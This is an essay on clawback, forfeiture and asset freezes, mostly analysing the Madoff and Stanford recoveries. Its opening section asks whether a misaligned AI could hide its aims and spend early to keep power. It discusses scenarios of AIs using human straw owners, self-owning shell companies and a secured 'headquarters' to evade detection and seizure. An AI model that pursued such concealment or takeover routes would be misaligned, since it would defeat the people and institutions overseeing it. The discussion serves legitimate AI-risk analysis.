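# Clawback and forfeiture of wealth already spent or passed to third parties

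## The objection that spent money is safe

Clawback and forfeiture are legal ways to take back wealth that a wrongdoer has already spent, given away or turned into goods. In a clawback, a trustee appointed by a court to collect a failed firm's assets and share them among its creditors recovers money or property that has left the wrongdoer's hands. A receiver does much the same job outside bankruptcy. In a forfeiture, the state permanently takes ownership of property tied to an offence, either after a criminal conviction or by winning a civil suit against the property itself. Trustees and prosecutors use these tools after frauds, bankruptcies and corruption scandals, often years after the money was spent or transferred.

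That delay bears on whether a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could turn money into lasting power, as some writers on AI safety worry. One reassuring answer is that a hostile AI could be rich only until somebody noticed, because its wealth would depend on other people's cooperation. A bank balance is a claim that a bank has to honour, and title to a building is an entry in a register that courts and police enforce. Once the bank, courts and police decided that the owner was an enemy, the balance and the title would be worth little to it.

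The objection is that such an AI would not wait to be noticed. It would spend while its money still worked. The argument has three premises:

1. Institutions act against an actor only once they see it as hostile.
2. Until then, its money buys whatever anyone else's would.
3. What it has bought stays useful to it afterwards.

If all three hold, a hostile AI does best to hide its aims and spend early, so that its account is empty by the time the authorities freeze it. The history of recovery is most informative about the claim that purchases stay useful. It includes several cases in which somebody spent first and faced the authorities later. Trustees have spent years pursuing money from Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Governments have seized yachts, lessors have lost airliners in Russia, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought equipment and chemicals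 before its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

### Hiding, buying and being honoured

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives the most concrete account of an AI that spends early. He imagines a large population of AI systems that mostly behave themselves, earn money for the companies running them, and wait for a chance to overpower humanity. People could shut down the few places that house most of the servers, so the AIs need what he calls a headquarters, which is property where they can run servers and factories without interference. Human allies rent the servers and buy the land. Because humans officially own the property, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect.

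Karnofsky presents these details as speculative, and his subject is conflict, so he says little about what a court could do to the headquarters once somebody identified it. He would probably answer that discovery might come too late, since he suggests that the site could by then have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it. This claim goes further than the premise that purchases stay useful, because it makes them a defence against seizure.

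Company law might make the hiding easier. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argued that a program controlling a limited liability company could trade and gather wealth under the company's identity while concealing that it was a program. Most American states, he wrote, sold companies without learning who was behind them. In countries that require human representatives, a program could hire people to fill those roles and instruct them, or set up two companies that own each other. LoPucki acknowledged that ownership registers can expose such a circle of companies, and that a hired shareholder might ignore instructions or reveal who gives them.

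Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, so any fortune an AI had would sit with a straw owner, a person who holds legal title to property on behalf of its real owner. Pearson concludes that there is nothing to threaten an agent with. A creditor or prosecutor may still have someone to pursue, however, since the straw owner has a name, an address and property of their own.

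Institutions might also act before they see any hostility. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* discusses a proposal to make firms liable for dealing with an agent that is unregistered or has no capital behind it. The rule would bind the firms that sell computing power and move money, which even an agent with no human in charge has to use. A missing registration would then be reason enough for them to refuse the agent's money. But this is only a proposal, and a straw owner with valid papers might well get past it. The premise that institutions act late still looks sound for an actor that hides well.

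The claim that an AI's money buys what anyone's would is sound for some purchases and doubtful for others. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) observes that money buys capital goods easily but converts badly into labour, especially talent. This may not matter to an AI that supplies its own labour. But the goods that money buys most easily, such as servers, buildings and vehicles, are also the easiest for a court officer to find and seize.

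Writers also disagree about how readily institutions would stop honouring a claim. *Dos Capital* notes that groups with much wealth and little power have commonly lost their wealth. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast episode with Daniel Filan, Assadi makes the opposing case. Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth something like a trillion dollars, and could win a war over it. He thinks they don't because every other owner would fear being next, and would work and invest less. He cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where by his figures industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Filan replied that confiscation frightens only those owners who see themselves in the victim's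 place.

Assadi and Filan were discussing whether AIs would respect human property, but their exchange also helps with the opposite case, in which a state seizes an AI's property. If a state takes the servers of a hostile AI that has been exposed, ordinary owners have little reason to worry. Many would worry if it also took back the wages of the people who cleaned the building and the payments to the company that supplied its power. Courts have faced that choice in fraud cases, and this worry explains much of where they stop recovering money.

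### Four fates of spent money

By the time a wrongdoer is exposed, he may have turned his money into something he still holds, such as a machine, a house, a boat or shares. He may have given it away or overpaid for something, leaving someone else richer at his creditors' expense. He may have paid a fair price to an honest seller. Or he may have used up what he bought, as with fuel, rent and hours of work.

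These outcomes overlap because every purchase involves both the money paid and the thing bought. If the wrongdoer pays an honest dealer the market price for a truck, the dealer's honesty protects the money from recovery but not the truck. If he pays an honest power company for electricity, the company's money is equally secure, but no asset is left to recover. Whether spent wealth can be recovered therefore depends on both who received the money and what became of the goods.

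A receiver can sue to recover spent money even when the seller was honest and the purchase has been used up. Allen Stanford ran a Ponzi scheme in Texas, paying earlier investors with the money of later ones, and took more than $7 billion before regulators uncovered the fraud in 2009. He paid a cable network, Golf Channel, $5.9 million for two years of commercials and sponsorship credits aimed at wealthy viewers. The network delivered everything it had promised. Stanford's receiver sued three years after the contract ended and asked for all of the money back. The commercials could not be returned, and any investors they had attracted had already handed over their savings. The remaining dispute was whether clawback rules required Golf Channel to return the $5.9 million.

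### Clawback, forfeiture and freezing

A clawback requires a fraudulent transfer, which is a payment or gift that a court can undo because the payer either meant to put assets beyond his creditors' reach or was insolvent and got too little in return. The second ground requires no proof of bad intent. The transfer must also fall within the reach-back period, a set length of time before the bankruptcy filing or lawsuit. The US Bankruptcy Code sets this period at two years, and many state statutes allow longer.

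*The Importance of Good Faith in Fraudulent Transfer Analysis*, an article for bankruptcy practitioners, describes a two-step process under the Bankruptcy Code. The trustee first has the transfer undone, then recovers the property or, if the court so orders, its value. A recipient who has spent the money can therefore still owe it.

The trustee may sue the initial transferee, who received the property directly from the wrongdoer, and any subsequent transferee, who got it from someone further down the chain. Both have a defence built from the same two ideas:

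- Value is what a recipient gave in exchange, and it includes the cancelling of a real debt. Affection does not count.
- Good faith describes a recipient who neither knew of the fraud nor ignored facts that called for inquiry.

An initial transferee who acted in good faith keeps what he received to the extent that he gave value for it. A subsequent transferee is safe if he gave value in good faith without knowing that the original transfer could be challenged, and so are the good-faith recipients after him. The article explains that Congress required good faith at every step to stop a wrongdoer from washing property through an accomplice.

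Courts disagree on the test of good faith, though many ask what a reasonable person would have investigated. Some brokers who had sold worthless notes for a Florida Ponzi scheme argued that their commissions matched industry standards. The court took the commissions anyway, because the brokers had skipped minimal checks that would have revealed the scheme.

Unlike clawback, forfeiture does not require an insolvent wrongdoer or any creditors. Prosecutors start by connecting the property to an offence, not by examining what anyone paid for it. This often requires tracing, which means proving that a particular asset was bought with particular money. If they succeed, the state owns the asset. Victims may later receive some of the proceeds, but only if the state passes them on.

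A freeze bans the use or movement of property without changing who owns it, so the money in a frozen account does not go to the holder's creditors or the treasury. An authority can impose one quickly, before anyone has settled who should end up with the money. A freeze only stops future payments, whereas a clawback can recover payments already made.

All of these powers are limited to the court's jurisdiction. LoPucki, writing about companies controlled by algorithms, notes that a government can seize only assets still in its territory, and owners can move assets abroad.

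### One hundred, spent five ways

Suppose a fraudster owes his investors far more than he owns, and he spends 100 in the year before his bankruptcy. He pays a dealer 50 for machines worth 40, overpaying by 10. He gives 20 to friends, pays 20 in wages at market rates, and spends 10 on electricity. Everyone who dealt with him was honest, and every transfer fell within the reach-back period.

| What he spent | What a trustee can reach for creditors | What the state can reach by forfeiture |
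|---|---|---|
| 40 on machines he still holds | The machines, at whatever they fetch | The machines, if prosecutors can tie them to the fraud |
| 20 on gifts | The gifts, or their value | Whatever prosecutors can still find and trace |
| 10 on overpayment | The excess, if the court finds the price too far off | Probably nothing from an honest dealer |
| 20 on wages | Normally nothing | Nothing |
| 10 on electricity | Normally nothing | Nothing |

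The machines are the simplest item. The fraudster still has them, so the trustee can collect and sell them without a clawback. If the used machines sell for half their purchase price, the creditors get back only 20 of the 40 spent on them. The trustee and the state may also both claim the machines, but only one can take them.

The friends have no defence to a clawback, however innocent they were, because they gave nothing in return. If one of them spent his share on a holiday, he still owes the trustee its value. Prosecutors relying on forfeiture of the gift itself would then have nothing to seize. The trustee, however, has to find the friends, sue each of them, and hope they can pay.

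If a fraudster pays a dealer 50 for goods worth 40, under the federal wording the dealer keeps 40 and returns 10, provided that the trustee proves the fraudster meant to cheat his creditors. The model statute that most states have adopted gives a complete defence to anyone who took in good faith and for "reasonably equivalent value" (Cook 2016). A dealer could argue that goods worth 40 are close enough to a price of 50, and some courts might agree. A dealer who knew about the fraud would have neither protection and might have to return the whole 50.

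Stanford's receiver argued that commercials for a Ponzi scheme had no value to its creditors, since they could only bring in more victims and deepen its insolvency. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Texas rejected this argument in *Janvey v. Golf Channel*. It held that judges must assess value objectively, as of the time of the transaction. A seller is protected if he fully performed a lawful contract at a fair market price in the ordinary course of his business, even if nothing remains for creditors to sell. The court listed food, utilities, office supplies and employees' pay among the things that must count as value. A lower court had already pointed out that, under the receiver's rule, the companies that supplied Stanford's offices with water and power would also have to repay the receiver.

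Some courts have disagreed. In *Janvey v. Golf Channel* (2016), the federal appeal ruling that followed, the Fifth Circuit let the network keep its money because Texas law governed the case, but added that it read federal bankruptcy law and other states' statutes differently. It had held, for example, that under Washington's statute services that furthered a Ponzi scheme were worth nothing as a matter of law, because the test was whether the payer's net worth had been preserved. On that reading, a trustee might recover part of the 20 in wages, most plausibly from people who had earned commissions by recruiting investors. The case for taking money from the fraudster's bookkeeper or power company is much weaker. In an earlier opinion in the same dispute, later withdrawn, the Fifth Circuit accepted that electricity might benefit creditors by keeping a building from deteriorating.

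So the trustee can recover at most 70, or 50 if the machines sell at half price, before paying his lawyers. Forfeiture could bring the state up to 60 if the friends still have their gifts. The workers and the power company keep the other 30.

The effect of a freeze on these figures would have depended on its timing. If the bank had frozen the account before the spending began, it would have saved all 100. Afterwards the account would have been empty, but a freeze on the fraudster's other assets could still have hurt him, because he needed to pay for electricity and workers to keep the machines running. Many purchases depend on further payments to people who can refuse them, which those who say that spent money is safe tend to overlook.

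In any real case, it is therefore worth asking whether anyone could take back the thing or the money, and whether the spending had already achieved its purpose.

A trustee may be able to recover a payment but not what it bought, or the reverse. For example, a trustee may recover a gift in full even if the friend who received it has already returned the favour. Nobody will recover wages, but the workers may have built something that the fraudster still owns, which a trustee can sell. Neither was recoverable for Stanford's commercials. The network kept the money, and the broadcasts had ended years before the lawsuit.

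Creditors care mainly about the first question, and a trustee who returned 70 out of 100 would have served them very well. For someone worried about a hostile actor's power, the unrecovered 30 could matter more than the 70, depending on what the wages and electricity had produced and who held the results when the authorities arrived.

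## Madoff's investors and the profits they had to return

Bernard Madoff ran a stockbroking firm in New York and took money from customers who believed he was investing it in shares, but he bought none for them. When customers asked for cash, he paid them out of other customers' deposits. He did this for decades, until FBI agents arrested him on 11 December 2008.

By then most of the money had gone to other customers. Anyone who had withdrawn more than he deposited was holding other people's savings, like the friends who received the fraudster's gifts in the earlier example, except that he thought he had earned the money. The withdrawals had also helped Madoff, because cheques that arrived on time persuaded customers, and the people they talked to, that the firm was sound, and new deposits followed. In 2008 the courts could not reverse that and could only decide who should keep the cash.

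The job of collecting it fell to Irving Picard, a New York lawyer whom a court named as trustee that same month. When an American brokerage fails, the Securities Investor Protection Act gives its customers first claim on what the trustee collects and gives the trustee the clawback powers of the Bankruptcy Code. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1970, advances up to $500,000 on each customer's claim. It also pays the trustee's expenses from a fund that the securities industry pays into.

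### Two years or six

Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Section 548(a)(1)(A) applies to payments made with actual intent to cheat creditors, and section 548(a)(1)(B) applies when an insolvent payer received too little value in return.

Intent was the easier ground to prove in the Madoff case because of a rule that lawyers call the Ponzi scheme presumption. Someone who pays old investors with new investors' money must know that the last to invest will lose, so courts treat each such payment as made with intent to defraud. Only the payer's state of mind counts for this test, so a payment from Madoff was a fraudulent transfer even if the investor who received it knew nothing of the fraud.

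Section 548(c) of the Bankruptcy Code gives an investor a defence if she received payments in good faith and gave value for them. Her deposits count as value because Madoff owed them back to her, and each payment cancelled part of that debt.

The two-year window covers little of a fraud that ran for decades. Section 544(b) lets the trustee reach back further by bringing any claim that an actual unsecured creditor could have brought under state law. New York gave creditors six years at the time, and Picard sued hundreds of customers for six years of withdrawals.

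The obstacle was section 546(e), a safe harbour for securities payments. It bars a trustee from undoing a payment that a stockbroker made to settle a trade or in connection with a securities contract. Congress wanted to stop one firm's bankruptcy from spreading through the markets as trustees reversed completed transactions. The section bars claims under section 544(b) and claims that the debtor received too little value in return for a payment. A trustee can still claim under section 548(a)(1)(A) that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors, but only for payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing.

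Picard argued that the safe harbour could not protect payments from a broker who had never traded. In December 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled against him in a group of cases including one against the Ida Fishman Revocable Trust. Customers had signed agreements authorising Madoff to buy and sell securities for them. The judges held that these were securities contracts whether or not he honoured them, and that he had paid the withdrawals in connection with them. Customers who had every reason to think Madoff was a real stockbroker could claim the protection given to stockbrokers' clients. The Supreme Court declined to hear Picard's appeal in 2015.

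The ruling protected most withdrawals made before December 2006 from clawback, however much profit they contained. The Second Circuit found that the same safe harbour also barred $6 billion in clawback claims by a group of feeder funds, which had collected money from their own investors and placed it with Madoff. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*.

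Judges have denied the safe harbour to customers who actually knew that Madoff was not trading, so the six-year period still applies to them. Knowledge takes a long time to prove, though. In March 2026 a bankruptcy judge was hearing argument about it in a case begun in 2009 over the Fairfield feeder funds (Picard, 2026, *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report*).

### Counting cash and ignoring the statements

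The trustee determined who had profited using what he calls the net investment method, which subtracts the cash each customer withdrew from the cash that customer paid in. Customers with a positive balance are net losers and have claims against the estate, while those with a negative balance are net winners and may owe the estate money.

Many customers wanted to be paid the balances on their last statements, dated 30 November 2008, which showed years of steady gains and around which they had planned their lives. Paying by statement balance gives a different result from paying by deposits minus withdrawals. Suppose the estate holds 0.5 million and has two customers. The first deposited 1.0 million, withdrew nothing, and has a statement showing 3.0 million. The second deposited 1.0 million, withdrew 1.6 million, and has a statement still showing 1.0 million. If the trustee uses the statements,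 he pays the first customer 0.375 million and the second 0.125 million, although the second has already withdrawn 0.6 million more than they deposited. If he uses deposits minus withdrawals, the first customer gets the whole 0.5 million, plus whatever the trustee can recover from the second.

The Second Circuit approved the cash method in August 2011. Madoff had invented the gains on the statements and assigned them as he pleased, so dividing the money by statement balance would have let the "whim of the defrauder" determine who got paid. The judges added that this would let customers who had already withdrawn imaginary profits gain again at the expense of those who had left their money in. Three groups of customers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, without success.

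The Second Circuit's 2011 and 2014 rulings seem inconsistent. In 2011 the court refused to treat Madoff's imaginary trading as real, but in 2014 it gave payments from the same imaginary accounts the protection that Congress had meant for real securities business. The best way to reconcile the rulings is probably to treat them as answers to different questions. The 2011 case was about how to divide a limited pool among victims, and a made-up balance is a poor guide to that. In 2014 the court had to decide how long an innocent person must wait before a payment becomes final, and for that question his innocence matters much more than whether Madoff traded.

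Some customers then challenged how the cash method treated transfers between Madoff accounts, which were often made within a family. Picard credited the receiving account only with the real money still in the sending account. If a father had already withdrawn his whole deposit and then transferred a paper balance of $2 million to his daughter, her account started at zero, and any cash she later withdrew counted as profit. Courts upheld this treatment in 2014, 2016 and 2017.

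Aaron Blecker denied receiving the withdrawals that his statements marked "PW", for profit withdrawal. The bankruptcy court held a trial in 2018 and accepted the firm's own books as evidence that the payments had gone out. On appeal, the Second Circuit noted that Blecker had gone along with the entries for 23 years. The courts therefore rejected Madoff's records as evidence of trades but relied on them as evidence of cash payments. The distinction makes some sense because Madoff had to keep track of the cash to keep the fraud going, but it left a customer with poor records of his own at a serious disadvantage.

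The strongest criticism of the method is that it ignores inflation. American prices rose by roughly 80% between 1988 and 2008. A customer who deposited $1.0 million in 1988 and withdrew $1.6 million just before the collapse had lost purchasing power, yet he counts as a net winner. Customers with claims asked for an inflation adjustment, and one asked for interest, but the Second Circuit held in 2015 that the statute allowed neither.

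### One investor's account

If an investor deposits 1.0 million, then withdraws 1.35 million before the two-year window opens and another 0.25 million inside it, he has taken out 1.6 million in total. His fictitious profit is the 0.6 million he withdrew beyond his deposit.

Suppose the investor acted in good faith. His early withdrawals had already returned his deposit and 0.35 million more, so when the window opened Madoff's firm owed him nothing. The 0.25 million he withdrew afterwards therefore cancelled no debt, and because he gave no value for it, he must return all of it. He keeps the earlier 0.35 million, which was other people's money, because section 546(e) stops the trustee from recovering withdrawals made before the window.

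Without the safe harbour, the trustee could have claimed the full 0.6 million if the investor's early withdrawals all fell within the last six years. If he made them in the 1990s, New York's own time limit would have barred their recovery anyway. So section 546(e) saved this investor up to 0.35 million, which would otherwise have gone to the net losers.

The defence of value matters more to an investor whose deposit was still partly outstanding. If he had withdrawn 0.8 million of a 1 million deposit before the window opened, Madoff's firm still owed him 0.2 million. Only 0.05 million of the 0.25 million he withdrew inside the window was then profit, and an innocent investor returns only that. An investor who fails the good-faith test must return the whole 0.25 million, including the last 0.2 million of his deposit, and claim against the estate as a creditor. Courts disagreed for years about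 what that test requires, mostly in cases against banks and funds.

With the original figures, if the investor knew Madoff was not trading and made all his withdrawals within six years of the collapse, the trustee could demand the whole 1.6 million.

### Who gave the money back

The Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026), the trustee's public account of the case, sets out the terms of the larger settlements.

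| Who paid | Amount | First court approval |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Jeffry Picower, a customer | $5 billion to the trustee, about $2.2 billion to the US government | January 2011 |
| Tremont feeder funds | $1.025 billion | September 2011 |
| Kingate feeder funds | $860 million | August 2019 |
| Thema International, a feeder fund | $687 million | October 2017 |
| Carl Shapiro, a customer, and related parties | $550 million, and $75 million to the government | December 2010 |
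| JPMorgan Chase, Madoff's bank | $543 million | February 2014 |
| Union Bancaire Privée, a Swiss bank, and others | $519 million | January 2011 |
| Luxembourg Investment Fund, a feeder fund | $498 million | June 2025 |
| Herald and Primeo feeder funds | $497 million | December 2014 |
| US Internal Revenue Service | $326 million | December 2011 |
| Saul Katz, Fred Wilpon and partners | $162 million | June 2012 |

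The trustee's share of the first nine comes to about $10.2 billion, or two-thirds of everything he has recovered. Almost a third of all his recoveries came from the estate of Picower, one of Madoff's oldest and wealthiest clients, who died in 2009. The whole deal with the estate was worth $7.2 billion (Jamaica Observer, *US judge OKs US$7.2B deal against Madoff beneficiary*, 2011). Of that, $5 billion went to the trustee for Madoff's direct customers, and the government kept the rest as a forfeiture. Other customers appealed, and the money did not reach the trustee until July 2012.

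No later decision would have forced an innocent customer to pay that much. But Picower's estate settled almost four years before the Second Circuit limited the trustee to two years of withdrawals, and prosecutors, who are not bound by section 546(e), had a forfeiture claim to the same money. Picower also had not spent the money, so his estate could return it.

The Fairfield and Harley feeder funds had passed most of the money on to their own investors and bankers. The Fairfield funds accepted a judgment of about $3 billion in 2011 and paid $70 million, although they also gave up $730 million of their own claims. Harley never answered the trustee's complaint over roughly $1 billion, and he won by default. The trustee has been trying to recover the money from the funds' investors and bankers ever since.

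Funds with claims of their own were much better payers. A fund could withdraw hundreds of millions of dollars during the reach-back period and still be a net loser. Section 502(d) of the Bankruptcy Code bars such a creditor from collecting anything until it returns what it owes. A creditor that returns a payment can usually add the amount to its claim, because its loss has grown by that amount. Maxam, a feeder fund, repaid $97.8 million in 2013 and received an allowed claim of more than $276 million. About $215 million of that was its net investment, and the other $61 million or so was half of a further claim that the trustee had bargained down. At the rate the trustee has paid customers since, a claim of that size is worth about $200 million.

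The Luxembourg Investment Fund handed over no cash. According to SIPC (2025), the fund agreed to return $498.3 million, everything it had received from Madoff's firm, and the trustee allowed it a claim of about $758.8 million. By then the trustee had paid other customers about 71.5% of their claims, so the fund was due a catch-up payment of about $543 million. He deducted the $498.3 million from the total of that payment and the fund's SIPC advance, and sent the fund the remaining $45.1 million.

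Katz and Wilpon, who owned the New York Mets baseball team, also paid mostly out of their own claims. They agreed to return $162 million, six years of fictitious profits from their accounts that had made money, and signed over about $177 million of claims from the accounts that had lost money. The trustee's distributions on those claims covered some $123 million of what they owed. The partners paid roughly another $41 million, including interest, in instalments that ended in June 2021.

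Madoff's firm pretended to collect dividends on 126 accounts for foreign customers and to withhold American tax on them, then sent the Internal Revenue Service real cash for that tax. Because there were no shares, there were no dividends to tax, and the government agreed to return $326 million.

JPMorgan paid $325 million to settle the trustee's attempt to undo transfers, and $218 million over claims that its conduct had harmed customers. It also forfeited $1.7 billion to the government in a separate agreement with prosecutors.

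Little of the money the trustee has collected came from assets Madoff's firm still owned. Picard reported receipts of $15.378 billion to 31 March 2026, of which about $14.2 billion, or 92%, came from settlements with recipients and payments by customers. Cash and securities left in the firm supplied $866 million, and interest and investment earnings on the recovered money added about $230 million.

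The trustee raised $6.5 million from an air charter business, $645,000 at auctions and $91,037 from sports tickets. US marshals sold Madoff's homes and boats for the government, so those proceeds are not in the trustee's total. The trustee spent billions on litigation but recovered only $809,850 from suppliers, $10,674.74 from employees and $144,500 from recipients of political contributions. Some of these recoveries will be low because the sums involved were small, and some because the law protects sellers who gave fair value, the rule that saved Golf Channel in the Stanford case.

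### Seventeen years and $2.8 billion in costs

On 21 August 2026 the Madoff Recovery Initiative put the total that Picard had recovered or had agreements to recover at $15.485 billion. That is about 76% of allowed claims, which stood at $20.315 billion in the spring.

Reports often compare the recovery with a lower figure. Insurance Journal's *Bernie Madoff Customers to Recoup $498M, Payout Tops $15B* (2025) gives the trustee's estimate of customers' losses as $17.5 billion, and the recovery is about 88% of that. The $20.3 billion figure seems to be higher largely because people who repaid money received claims for it. It is the fairer one to use, because counting repayments as recoveries but leaving out the claims they created makes the result look better than it is.

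The trustee recovered money quickly at first. A feeder fund called Optimal settled for more than $235 million within six months of the collapse. By September 2012, less than four years after the collapse, he had set aside $8.1 billion for customers, more than half of his present total. Customers had received 38% of their claims by then and 57% by the end of 2015. That share has risen by only about 16 percentage points in the ten years since.

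After the seventeenth distribution, in February 2026, SIPC (2026) reported that each customer had received about 72.8% of their claim, on top of an advance of up to $500,000. Together, the advance and the distributions have fully repaid everyone with a claim of up to $1.824 million, which covers 1,547 of the 2,291 accounts. The other 744 accounts have been repaid only in part.

Madoff Recovery Initiative's *Recoveries, Distributions and SIPC Commitment* (2025) gave the total as $14.829 billion on 23 October 2025. By August 2026 it had risen by about $656 million, mostly because of the Luxembourg deal. The American court had approved the deal in June 2025, but a Luxembourg court did not approve it until 27 November. The trustee then allowed the fund's claim and added the $498.3 million to the total, so three-quarters of the increase was money that the estate already held. But the deal also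 released reserves that he had kept in case the fund won its claim, and he could pay these out to other customers.

The rest came from ordinary settlements. The total rose by about $107 million between March and August 2026, and the largest settlement that could explain part of this increase is with the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state investment fund that had received Madoff money through Fairfield. In *Motion for Entry of Order Pursuant to Section 105(a)*, Picard (2026) asked the court on 31 March to approve a $75.5 million payment from the fund, which he had sued for $300 million in 2011.

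By the end of March 2026 SIPC had advanced $2.809 billion for administration, or 18 cents for each dollar recovered. The trustee's law firm, Baker & Hostetler, had received $1.835 billion of that in fees, and consultants had received $524 million. In August a judge awarded the firm another $33.1 million, according to the Madoff Recovery Initiative's published docket.

Customers bore none of this cost. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the estate pays its professionals before its creditors. If the Madoff estate had done so, the sum available to customers in March would have fallen from $15.4 billion to about $12.6 billion, or from 76% of their claims to 62%. The industry levy, which is available in few frauds, therefore raised the recovery rate considerably.

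It also leaves out everyone who was not a customer. Suppliers, tax authorities, employees and others have filed claims for about $1.7 billion, and the estate has nothing to pay them with. A supplier whom Madoff's firm had paid before it collapsed in December 2008 almost certainly kept the money, but one whose invoice was still unpaid is unlikely ever to be paid.

### The government's separate fund

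In the trustee's view, most of the people who filed claims were not legally customers, because they had invested in feeder funds and the funds held the accounts. Courts agreed in 2011, 2012 and 2013 that such investors had no customer claims, since they had given Madoff nothing directly and his firm did not know who they were. According to the Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026), the trustee denied 10,734 of 16,521 claims because the claimants had no account.

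These investors could turn to the Madoff Victim Fund, which the Department of Justice set up to distribute assets the government had obtained through forfeiture. Most of its money came from Picower's estate and JPMorgan. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, ran the fund and paid people who had lost money through feeder funds as well as direct customers. He measured losses in cash, as the trustee did.

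The fund made its first payments in November 2017, almost nine years after Madoff's arrest, but finished before the trustee did. The Star's *Bernard Madoff victims collect final payment* (2025) reports a last distribution of $131.4 million, which raised victims' average recovery to 93.71% of their proven losses. In all, the fund paid about $4.3 billion to 40,930 claimants.

Forfeiture let prosecutors avoid the safe harbour for securities payments and send money to people who had no standing in the bankruptcy. But the victims got the money only because the Department of Justice chose to give it to them.

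### Investors who had already spent the money

Net winners objected that they had broken no law. Many were retired and had lived on their withdrawals, and they had paid income tax on gains that never existed. The trustee was asking for money they had spent on rent, medical bills and school fees before they knew it belonged to somebody else.

American clawback law gives very little weight to whether a net winner has already spent the money. Under section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code, he still owes its value, as does a fraudster's friend who spent a gift on a holiday. An investor who put his last $250,000 into a Treasury bond owes the same amount as one who spent it on a nursing home.

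Lawyers for the net winners therefore argued that their clients had given value. A broker owes a customer the balance on his statement, they said, so each withdrawal had cancelled a real debt. This argument has some force, because a customer of an honest broker could sue for that balance, and Madoff could hardly have defended himself by pleading his own fraud. The courts answered that a customer might have had a claim against Madoff personally for the promised profits, but could not collect it from a fund that held other customers' deposits. The Second Circuit confirmed in 2020 that withdrawals beyond a customer's deposits were not for value. Customers also sought credit for tax they had paid, but the courts refused because the tax had gone to the government and had never been a deposit with Madoff.

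The net losers were just as innocent as the net winners, so no rule could solve the underlying problem. Every dollar that one group kept came out of the other's savings, and some net losers were also retired and had lost everything. It is hard to see why a customer should do better merely because he asked for his money sooner. The argument for leaving old payments alone is that people cannot plan if money they received years ago might still belong to somebody else. The two-year limit lets them plan, at the net losers' expense, though I am not sure two years is the right length. Congress wrote section 546(e) with securities markets in mind, and I doubt anyone would have chosen it as the way to share out the losses of a Ponzi scheme.

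The trustee relaxed the rule for customers it would have ruined. He ran a hardship programme and dropped suits against those who could show that they could not repay. Others settled, often over several years.

Those who refused could delay repayment for many years. In April 2022, more than thirteen years after the collapse, the trustee won a judgment of $16.88 million against members of the Sage family and two associated businesses. They lost their appeal in August 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2024. The businesses had meanwhile passed some of the money to individual relatives, and in 2023 the trustee filed three more suits to recover it. He dropped one and settled another. The third, against Malcolm Sage and Lynne Florio, was still open at the end of March 2026.

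## People and banks that received Madoff's money second-hand

Most of the money that the Fairfield and other feeder funds withdrew from Madoff's firm had gone to their own investors, so the trustee, Irving Picard, sued those investors. The safe harbour for securities payments mostly does not block these suits, because they rely on Madoff's intent to defraud. When Picard reported to the court in April 2026, 50 of the suits were still open.

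The money typically moved in three steps. Madoff's firm paid a feeder fund that had asked to withdraw some of its balance. The fund used the cash to redeem (buy back) shares from a bank. The bank had held the shares to back a product it had sold to a client, and when the client cashed in, the bank paid him.

### Whom a trustee can sue

In this chain the feeder fund is the initial transferee, and the bank and its client are subsequent transferees. Section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee sue all of them, and anyone for whose benefit the debtor made the payment, such as a company director whose personal debt the company paid off. The trustee can recover the same money only once.

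Later recipients have a much stronger defence than the first, as Hollander and Sabatino (2022) explain in *Fraudulent Transfers*. Suppose Madoff's firm pays a fund 100 when it owes the fund only 40 of its deposits. Even an honest fund keeps 40 and returns 60, because an initial transferee is protected only up to the value it gave. Now suppose the fund pays that 100 to a bank for shares worth 40. The bank keeps all 100 if it acted in good faith and did not know that the first payment could be undone, because a subsequent transferee who gave any value has a complete defence. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the test is what the recipient gave up, so the debtor need not have gained anything from the exchange. However, a bank that gave very little for a large sum would presumably struggle to show good faith.

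The difference probably arises because a feeder fund dealt with Madoff directly, while the bank dealt with a fund that appeared to own its money.

If the bank has a defence, its client is usually protected too. Section 550 protects every good-faith recipient after the bank, including one who gave nothing in return. If the client gave the money to his daughter as a wedding present, she could keep it, whereas a friend who received the same sum directly from Madoff would have to pay it back.

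The trustee therefore cannot recover money from an honest recipient who gave something in exchange for it, or from any honest person who receives it after him. The trustee can still sue earlier recipients, but will recover little if they have no money. The trustee has a judgment of roughly $1 billion against Harley, the feeder fund that never answered the complaint, but how much customers get from it depends on whether the people Harley paid were honest.

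The same rule protects people outside investment fraud cases. When a wrongdoer hires a building firm, the firm is the initial transferee, and its bricklayers and suppliers receive the money second-hand. If the wrongdoer overpaid, the firm may have to return the excess, but the trustee cannot take it from bricklayers who did their work and suspected nothing.

Many courts count a recipient as a transferee only if it controlled the money, meaning it was free to use it for its own purposes. A bank that held fund shares only for its client, and had to pass the cash straight on, may be a mere conduit. The client would then count as the one who received the money from the fund.

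If a court disregards the party that dealt with the debtor, the next recipient becomes the initial transferee and loses the complete defence. Trustees therefore have a reason to argue for this, although a federal court in Utah rejected one such attempt in 1990. The label could matter in one Madoff case, in which Madoff's firm paid $87 million to the Dublin branch of the French bank BNP Paribas from an account that belonged to an investment company, Legacy Capital. The trustee calls these payments initial transfers. If the court agrees, the bank may be protected only up to the value it gave.

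### When the money changes form

Section 550 refers to recovering "the property transferred", and courts disagree about what happens when a recipient sells that property and spends the proceeds.

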